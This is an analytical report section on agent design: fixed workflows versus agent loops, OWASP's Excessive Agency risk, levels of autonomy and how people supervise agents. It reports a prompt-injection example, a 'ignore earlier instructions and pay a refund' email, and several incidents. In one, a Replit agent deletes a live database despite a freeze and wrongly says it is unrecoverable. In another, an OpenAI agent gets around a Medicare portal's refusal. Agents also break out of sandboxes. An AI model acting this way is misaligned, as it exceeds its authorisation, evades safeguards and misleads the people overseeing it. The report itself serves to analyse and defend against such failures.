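Google wants the model to handle only the steps that need judgement. It wants code to handle the routing, which was not the case in the graph that Dennis and colleagues tested. Google accepts that a traditional program covering every edge case would be impractical.

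### One refund, handled two ways

Google's example is a customer who wants a refund. In the single-agent version, the model has five tools: fetch the purchase history, read the refund policy, issue a refund, send an email and close the ticket. The prompt lists the steps in that order and instructs the model to follow them strictly. The program runs an ordinary agent loop, so the model could still issue the refund before checking the purchase history, or never check it.

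The workflow version has these paths:

```
fetch history -> judge eligibility -> router
router, if "true":  issue refund -> write and send email -> close ticket
router, otherwise:  close ticket
```

Two of these steps are small agents. The one that judges eligibility has only the policy tool, and its instructions tell it to answer "true" or "false". The one that writes the email has only the email tool. Ordinary code runs the other steps.

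| Error | Single agent | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Refund before the history check | Possible | Impossible |
| Ticket left open after a refund | Possible | Only if a step fails |
| Policy never read | Possible | Possible |
| Wrong decision on eligibility | Possible | Possible |
| Email written but not sent | Possible | Possible |
| No email to a customer whose request fails | Possible | Happens every time |

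The edges guarantee the order of the nodes, as they do in LangGraph, but two of the five tools are inside the small agents. Only the prompt tells the eligibility agent to read the policy, so it may answer from a general idea of how refunds work. The email agent may write an email without calling the tool that sends it. A programmer could prevent both errors by having code fetch the policy beforehand and send the email afterwards.

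The last error in the table is the programmer's. When a request fails, the workflow closes the ticket without telling the customer. The single agent's instructions include sending an email after the refund decision and don't limit this to successful requests, so a competent model would probably have told the customer.

The router is also faulty because it looks for the letters "true" anywhere in the eligibility agent's reply. If the agent ignores the required format, the customer gets a refund when it writes "It is not true that the item was faulty" but not when it writes "Eligible". Later in the same post, Google describes this agent as returning a structured answer with one field for eligibility and another for the reason. With the published router, an answer of "false" would still lead to a refund if the reason contained the word "true". Reading the eligibility field directly would fix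 this, but until someone notices the fault, the code will make the same mistake on every such reply.

Google also presents the workflow as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in an email or other input. If a message tells the model to ignore all earlier instructions and pay a refund, the single agent might call the refund tool. In the workflow, the agent that judges the complaint doesn't have that tool, and Google says the runtime has no path to an unauthorised action.

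This is true of actions outside the graph, such as deleting the customer's account. But the graph contains a path from "true" to a refund, so a dishonest email only has to get the model to answer "true" to trigger one. The published code doesn't show how the refund function obtains the amount, so it is unclear whether the sender could influence that too.

#### What Google measured

With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the single agent used 5,152 tokens and took 7.2 seconds per run, while the workflow used 2,265 tokens and took 5.7 seconds. The workflow used 56% fewer tokens, which Google rounds to 50%, and took about a fifth less time. Google calls these results "illustrative" and used mock responses in place of real services.

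The savings come from fewer model calls and less repeated context. If the model requests one tool at a time, the single agent needs six model calls, one for each tool and one for the final reply, and each call includes the record of everything before it. The workflow needs four calls, two for each small agent. Google also says workflows control which data passes between nodes, so the email agent doesn't have to receive every earlier tool result.

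Google gives no success rate for either version and doesn't say how many runs it made. Its main argument is about reliability, so the figures support only the secondary claim that workflows are cheaper and faster.

#### Graphs and ordinary code

Google concedes part of OpenAI's April 2025 complaint, saying that static graphs quickly become cumbersome when a process needs retries, extra information or complicated branches. For these cases, ADK 2.0 has dynamic workflows, which programmers write with ordinary Python loops and conditions, much as in LangGraph's Functional API. *ADK for Go 2.0*, Google's announcement of the Go version, instead warns that complex orchestration written as ad-hoc control flow "gets brittle fast".

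Both warnings concern the programmer's convenience, since either style can enforce the same order of steps.

### Graph Harness: the loop as a scheduler

The refund example leaves out what happens when a step fails. If the payment service times out, the program could try again, change the request or abandon the plan. In a plain loop, the model would choose between these options. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Hu (2026) proposes Graph Harness, a design in which code controls that choice as well.

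Hu describes agents as schedulers, programs that decide which waiting job runs next. A scheduler has a ready set, 𝒰, of steps that could run now, and a policy, 𝒫, that picks from it. In a plain loop the ready set contains at most one step (|𝒰| ≤ 1), the one the model has just requested. The model chooses that step inside its call, where nobody can inspect the choice, and it might choose a different step from the same record on another run. In a graph, code computes the ready set from the edges and can start all the steps in it at once.

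Many current loops don't fit this description exactly, because a model can request several tools in one reply, as Claude Code did when it read two files together in the bug fix described earlier. Hu places such cases in a separate category, in which |𝒰| can exceed one but the model still decides what to run in parallel. The difference that remains is who works out which steps are ready, which matters more than the number of steps.

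Hu has three objections to the loop. Dependencies between steps exist only in the model's context, so the model may fail to account for them. Attempts to recover from a failure are unlimited. And the model can change its plan without leaving a reliable record of which plan governed which action. Developers can already partly answer the second objection by capping the number of turns, although a cap doesn't determine which remedies the model tries before reaching the limit.

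#### Fixed plans and ordered repairs

In Graph Harness, a planner, which may be a language model, writes the complete plan before any step runs. The plan is a directed acyclic graph, so no path leads back to an earlier step. Code rejects plans with faults such as cycles or unreachable steps. Once execution begins, the steps and edges cannot change. A different structure requires a new version of the plan, so anyone investigating a failure can tell which version was in use.

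Hu divides the work among three layers. The planning layer writes the plan, and the execution layer runs it and reports failures. The recovery layer must handle those failures in a fixed order, first retrying the step, then repairing its configuration, and only then requesting a new plan.

Suppose the shop's program can't get a tracking record. If the carrier's service timed out, a retry may be enough. If the shop's login has expired, a repair could supply a new one. If the planner forgot to include the step that finds the order number, only a new plan will help.

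The fixed order works badly in the last case. Hu says that retrying a step cannot fix a structural error such as a missing dependency, but also that the system must reject a request for a new plan until it has tried both a retry and a repair on every failed step. The program would have to send the same useless tracking request again before it could correct the plan. But the fixed order also lets the shop avoid an expensive new plan whenever a connection drops.

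Some steps are unsafe to repeat, so Hu wants designers to classify them by their side effects and allow fewer retries for steps that write data or notify people.

Each step *v* has a time limit τ*ᵥ* and allows up to *bᵥ* retries. Hu shows that a plan must finish within the sum of τ*ᵥ*(*bᵥ* + 1) over all its steps, plus the time allowed for people to respond. Ten steps with a limit of 60 seconds and two retries each would take at most 10 × 60 × 3 = 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. The proof covers one version of a plan, so it does not by itself limit how many new plans the system may try.

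It also doesn't show that the results are right. A step counts as complete when its output passes a check, which may be a line of code or an evaluation by another model. If the checks' errors are independent, Hu puts the chance that all outputs are correct at no less than the product of the checks' reliabilities. Ten checks that are each 95% reliable give a lower bound of about 60%. Human review or tests could raise that bound, but they could also do so in an open loop.

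The most questionable part of the design is its treatment of past failures. Hu keeps the failure history out of the context for executing steps, because old errors might distort later reasoning, and lets it affect later steps only through a new plan. Coding agents, by contrast, rely on reading the failed test to choose their next edit.

#### A survey of 70 projects

To show how common the loop is, Hu surveyed open-source agent projects. Hu found 340 repositories and removed copies, unsuitable projects and those with little public recognition, which left 70. Of these, 42 (60%) mainly used an agent loop. About 15% responded to outside events, 10% were state machines, 10% were hybrids and 5% were graphs.

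Two reviewers classified the projects and agreed well, with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. But Hu calls the selection subjective and presents the survey as qualitative evidence. The survey counts projects, not users, so a popular product has the same weight as a little-known one.

The percentages also depend on categories that are not clear-cut. The survey lists Codex as a state machine, but Hu's plan for a future experiment gives it as an example of an advanced agent loop, and Bolin describes it the same way. Both labels may be defensible, since a loop can run inside a program with named states, but labeling Codex differently would change the count.

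Hu also noticed that three of four graph projects got stuck in repeated failures, while none of seven state machines did, and takes this as a reason to restrict what graphs can do. The observation is surprising in an argument for graphs, but it rests on very few projects and on a judgement that Hu says other reviewers might not share.

#### Eleven turns against six rounds

Hu compares the two designs on an imaginary bug in a Python program's login code. The job has ten steps: two searches, two file reads, an analysis, two alternative patches, a test run, a documentation update and a report. The loop takes 11 turns. Graph Harness takes six rounds because it runs the two searches in parallel, then the two file reads, and later both patches and the documentation update.

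Much of the difference comes from how Hu wrote the example. In the loop's run, the first patch fails its tests, so the model must write and test another. In the graph's run, one patch fails because of a temporary error, the other succeeds, and the tests pass on the first attempt. Without the failed patch and its test, the loop would need nine turns. Requesting both searches in one reply and both reads in another would reduce that to seven, and requesting the patch and the documentation update together would reduce it to six, the same as the graph. The graph's total also leaves out the model call that writes the plan.

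The graph might still be more dependable, because code always starts independent steps together, while a model might not. But Hu says the example assumes ideal conditions, including a planner that correctly identifies every dependency and opportunity to work in parallel.

A more serious problem is that the two patches in the worked example contradict the paper's stated scope. Hu says that Graph Harness excludes competing branches, in which the system tries several approaches and stops the rest after one succeeds, and gives two different bug fixes as an example. But the worked example starts two different bug fixes at once and uses an "any of" join, which lets the next step begin when one branch has succeeded. When the second patch succeeds, the system skips the first.

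Hu draws a narrow formal distinction between "any of" and the excluded rule, "first of". "First of" would respond to the first branch to finish, whether it succeeded or failed, and would cancel the others partway through. But "any of", as defined, also skips branches that are still running, which must mean either stopping them or ignoring their results. This conflicts with Hu's statement elsewhere that "any of" runs every branch to completion, and with the table of permitted state changes, which has no move from "running" to "skipped". Excluding "first of" therefore doesn't settle what to do with the unfinished work of an abandoned branch, which is the problem the exclusion was meant to avoid.

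The example seems to break another of Hu's rules, that steps which write data must not run speculatively in parallel, because patches write to source files. If both patches edit the same file, the tests may run on a mixture of the two.

Even with separate copies of the project, the join may choose the wrong patch, because it accepts the first one that passes its own check, before the test suite runs. If the tests then fail, the system has already skipped the alternative and cannot return to it in the same plan. Under the recovery rules, it would have to retry the tests and try to repair the test step before requesting a new plan. The loop in Hu's example wrote another patch when its tests failed.

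#### A design without an experiment

Hu repeatedly acknowledges that the paper reports no experiment and no working version of Graph Harness. Hu's argument for it is theoretical, so it can't outweigh the tests in which models did better with the whole procedure in their prompt. It also doesn't show that Graph Harness would outperform LangGraph, which Hu describes as mature and widely used.

Hu proposes an experiment that would run 50 tasks ten times on each of seven systems, for 3,500 runs in total. The systems would use the same model and tools but add a planner, an enforced plan, parallel steps and stronger recovery in stages. This could separate effects that earlier studies mixed together. One stage would need changing, because the move from a loop to a graph also replaces the recovery rules.

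Hu estimates that building the graph system would take about 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple loop. Hu also guesses that only 30% to 40% of agent tasks contain steps that could naturally run in parallel. The other tasks would gain mainly from the limits on recovery and the clearer record.

Hu recommends LangGraph or a loop for jobs whose steps only become clear along the way, such as investigating an outage and fixing whatever is broken. Hu expects most bug fixes to suit a fixed plan, but this is doubtful. Agentless did worst relative to the leading agents when a bug report gave no clue where the fault was, and a planner would face the same uncertainty before it had read any code.

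### Workflows around agents, and inside them

Commercial frameworks increasingly offer both arrangements. Microsoft presents its open-source Agent Framework as the successor to its earlier Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. The framework has two main parts: agents that call tools, and graph-based workflows that connect agents with ordinary functions.

Microsoft distinguishes agents from workflows by how they delegate work, get human approval and recover from failure. In the agent style, a model delegates by calling other agents as tools, and a person approves particular tool calls as they arise. In a workflow, the graph connects the agents, and a person gives approval at points the designer chose in advance. After a partial failure, an agent depends on the retry logic inside each tool, while a workflow can resume from a checkpoint. Microsoft says, as Chase did in 2025, that most production systems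 combine the two, but it gives no count.

Salesforce says it mixed the styles in Agentforce, its platform for business agents, because earlier agents kept no record of which mandatory steps a user had completed and might send the user back to a finished one. They were also more likely to lose context in longer processes. The new version, which became generally available in February 2026, separates fixed execution from the model's reasoning. A saved list of completed steps might have prevented some of the repetition in an open loop too, so part of this complaint is about missing state, not about whether the model or the code chooses the next step.

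Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel management software, moved in the other direction. In Rippling's *Stop building AI for perfect conditions*, its head of AI, Ankur Bhatt, says the company began with separate agents for areas such as payroll and IT, and a simple router to choose between them. This design failed immediately because customers phrased their questions in ways the designers had not foreseen. One person might ask how many people were "onboarded" last week and another how many were "hired", and the system could interpret the two questions completely differently. Bhatt's team now lets the model reason about the request and gives it fixed workflows as tools for actions that need a predictable sequence.

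LangChain's June 2026 customer story, *How Rippling built production AI in 6 months with Deep Agents*, describes a system in which a supervising model chooses among five to seven specialised agents that look up data, search documents or make changes. When a customer uploads a file of bonuses, code converts it to the format that Rippling's internal tools expect. Another program stores long identification numbers under short names, because models had made up parts of the numbers when copying them. Code therefore handles copying and formatting, where a small mistake could have serious consequences, while a model still decides which kind of agent should act. The interface has a separate step for confirming actions.

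LangChain sells the tools involved and gives no failure rates for the old and new designs. Bhatt's account is still useful evidence about routing, because customers' questions are much harder to predict than the order of steps in a refund.

Google's approach and Rippling's can enforce the same rule. Suppose the online shop put its whole refund procedure, including the clerk's approval, inside one tool. An agent in an open loop could then decide when to call the tool, but it could not skip the approval unless it had some other access to the payment service.

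## Excessive agency: permissions, approval and accidents, 2023–2026

The damage an agent can do depends mostly on what it can reach and on whether a person or a program checks its actions first. Even a workflow with a fixed order of steps can pay a fraudulent refund if it has access to money, which an open loop without that access cannot do. In 2023 the security foundation OWASP included the problem of damaging actions by agents in its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, under the name "Excessive Agency".

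OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* and its earlier version, *LLM08*, give the same three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Both define excessive agency as a flaw that lets a system take damaging actions when the model's output is wrong for any reason, such as a fabrication, a misread request or instructions from a stranger. A better model will make fewer such mistakes, but reducing the worst possible damage requires changing the system around the model.

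### One mailbox, three remedies

OWASP's example of excessive agency is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has installed a ready-made mail tool that can also send them. A stranger sends an email containing instructions for the model, and the assistant forwards private messages to the stranger.

| Cause | In the mail assistant | Remedy |
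|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | The tool can send mail as well as read it | Use a tool that can only read |
| Too many permissions | The assistant's login allows sending | Ask the mail service for read-only access |
| Too much independence | Mail goes out before the owner sees it | Have the owner review each draft and press "send" |

Any one of these could have stopped the forwarding, but some are more reliable than others. A developer may later forget why the read-only tool was there and replace it with one that can also send mail. Read-only access would still prevent forwarding in that case, because the mail service itself rejects attempts to send. The review works only if the owner reads the draft. None of the remedies protects the summary, so a malicious email might still cause the model to leave out a warning from the owner's bank.

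OWASP uses "autonomy", its third cause, to mean acting without confirmation. Its causes cover two of the three questions in the first section: which actions the system allows and when a person must approve them. They do not cover the third, which is the freedom to pick the next step.

The remedies are harder to apply when the assistant has more to do. If the owner wants it to answer routine mail, it needs the sending function and the permission back, and only the review still protects the owner. OWASP also advises against open-ended tools. A program that has to save a file, for example, should get a tool for writing files rather than a shell that runs any command. Coding agents disregard this advice with good reason, since mini-SWE-agent did well with little more than a shell. A general assistant such as OpenClaw would lose most of its purpose if it followed the advice.

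Such agents have to be limited by other means. OWASP recommends that the receiving system, such as the mail server or the database, check every request against its own rules instead of trusting the model to judge what is allowed. It also recommends logs and rate limits, which reduce damage but don't prevent it. If the mail service accepts ten messages an hour and the owner checks the log every three hours, about 30 messages can go out before anyone notices.

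Excessive Agency has since risen from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on both expert opinion and thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, one of the project's backers, says expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly on this risk. A press release is weak evidence for his claim, but the accidents described below are consistent with it.

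### From operator to observer

OWASP treats a system's autonomy as either excessive or not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, divides autonomy into five levels, each named after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. The shop examples in the table are illustrations.

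| Level | What the user does | With a complaint about a late parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs every action | The clerk tells the agent to fetch the order, then to draft a reply |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point | The clerk checks the tracking record while the agent drafts, then rewrites the draft |
| 3. Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks | The agent asks whether the shop would rather refund or replace |
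| 4. Approver | Responds when the agent fails or reaches a risky step | The agent settles the complaint but asks before any refund above $50 |
| 5. Observer | Monitors, and can only switch the agent off | The agent settles everything, and the clerk reads the log |

Feng and colleagues put SWE-agent at the fourth level of autonomy and Voyager, the Minecraft player, at the fifth. AutoGPT's continuous mode would belong there too. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Feng and colleagues separate autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it scores on tests. The levels also leave out permissions, so an agent at level 1 can still destroy a company's records if its operator gives a careless order.

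Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risk grows with autonomy, and that developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents. The premise is plausible, because people have fewer chances to catch mistakes when they see fewer of an agent's decisions. But it does not justify a prohibition by itself, since risk also grows with every permission and few people conclude that agents should have no permissions.

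The case is stronger for irreversible actions. An approver sees a risky payment before it leaves the account, while an observer finds it in the log afterwards. The difference hardly matters for an edit to a spare copy of a program. A prohibition would also need an agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues had placed Voyager and The AI Scientist, a research system, at their top level a year earlier.

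The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that autonomy is risky, but human approval may not be a reliable safeguard. People who have to approve many actions stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Feng and colleagues also listed "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for their fourth level of autonomy.

Tight limits also create extra work. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a developer who must approve every command and file change can't start a large task and walk away. If a job takes 300 actions and each needs ten seconds of attention, the developer spends 50 minutes approving them, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

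This is a good argument against requiring approval for every step, but a weaker one against Mitchell and colleagues' position, because a level 4 agent asks only about risky steps. Whether they are right depends partly on how well people judge those requests.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. The study used a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' own programs, which covers many kinds of agent but can't show how single calls fit together into a job. It also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

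A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only about one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that long turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. It also cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though it concedes that the numbers are not comparable. Because that horizon is based on a 50% success rate, users who won't leave the model unsupervised for an afternoon may be right.

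People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

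That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because they found it slow or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. The interruptions show that users pay attention to the work, but give little evidence that they catch harmful commands in time.

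Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight but cautions that the model may not stop at the right moments.

In the wider sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with some safeguard, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, though Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

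Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic earns more when agents run for longer, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Instead of asking the user about each action, these sessions use a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change.

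Users approved 97% of permission requests, but most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, so many users had stopped looking at requests altogether.

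An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, replaced one ordinary approval request on screen. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

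The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 and left 110 approved. These results also count against level 4. Fatigue explains why the share of dangerous commands the testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed five in six when they were still fresh.

The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and people may read more carefully when their own data is at stake. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product. Its records of real use cover only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks could explain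 part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming tools online. He wrote on X that he had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

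The clearest fault was in the permissions, because the agent could reach the live records with the same access it used for development. The agent also had too much independence, since the freeze existed only as text in the conversation and no code enforced it. Having too many functions was not the main cause, because an agent that builds applications has to create and change databases.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the loss. If the agent had worked on a separate development database, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation afterwards, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation adds a little work, because someone has to move finished changes to the live database. These moves are rare and predictable, so they are a good point at which to require approval.

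An approval step on the command itself might have worked. Lemkin expected no changes, so a request to alter the database should have looked wrong to him. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so it would be unwise to rely on approval to protect the only copy of a company's records.

A graph would have helped only if its designer had anticipated this danger. An approval node like the one in the shop's refund graph protects the database if every destructive command has to pass through it. A graph that ran planning, coding and testing in order but gave the coding node a general database tool would have allowed the same deletion.

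The rollback mattered as much as any of these. Lemkin recovered his data because he checked the agent's account of the damage.

### The Medicare portal

In the second accident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament.

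OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal refused the agent's request and the agent got around the refusal. Officials believe that the files held aggregated statistics and no personal medical information. OpenAI said that its "models took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

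OWASP's causes fit this case less neatly. Services Australia had not given the agent permission to see the files, so there was none to withdraw. The agent had too much reach, because it only needed to read public pages and its internet connection let it do more. It also had too much independence, since nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for nearly two months.

The agent's persistence was part of the problem. When a program blocks an action in Claude Code, the model usually tries something else, and developers normally want that. Anthropic describes a milder example from its own offices. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site, and the automated check stopped it. Both agents tried to work around a refusal or a failure when they should have stopped or asked.

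A graph would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach. Research is hard to plan step by step, and even a fixed order such as "search, read, answer" would have included a node with internet access, where the breach could still have happened.

Narrower permissions could have prevented it, but restricting the agent to a list of approved websites might not have been enough. A government portal for health statistics is a sensible source for this task, so OpenAI might well have put it on the list. Stored copies of public pages would have been safer, because the agent would never have contacted the portal. But they would also have made the exercise less realistic, and an agent trained that way may learn less about finding current information.

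It was not practical for people to approve each action. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of test and training runs. Even if only one run in a million needed human review, that would be a thousand cases for every billion runs. Most of the checking would have to be automated, and an automated check could pause a run before the agent acted on an outside system in an unusual way.

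OpenAI has since added something similar. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off when they use the internet in an unplanned way. He said this let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That is much faster than in the Medicare case, but the alarm did not prevent the access.

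The slow response to the Medicare breach had little to do with the agent's design. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia had not detected the breach on its own, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

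On 10 November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review it had ordered. The published text, quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This is weaker than the new duty to report incidents that several news reports described. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters, reports that a new regulator will be able to impose heavy fines and that the government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027. Until such a law passes, companies decide for themselves whether to report incidents.

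### Staying within authorised scope

Agents crossed boundaries in other tests in 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite running in sandboxes meant to limit their effect on the outside world. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

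These cases suggest that permissions alone may not solve the problem, because people can misconfigure a sandbox like any other software. Unclear instructions can add to the risk. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents were allowed to attack only a simulated network but took unauthorized actions outside it. OpenAI reports that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet, which the institute considers a possible cause.

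Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A laboratory can run such a model in its own sandbox with alarms, but after release the limits depend partly on each customer's settings. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that these settings can be very loose. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written rules approving shell commands in advance, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.
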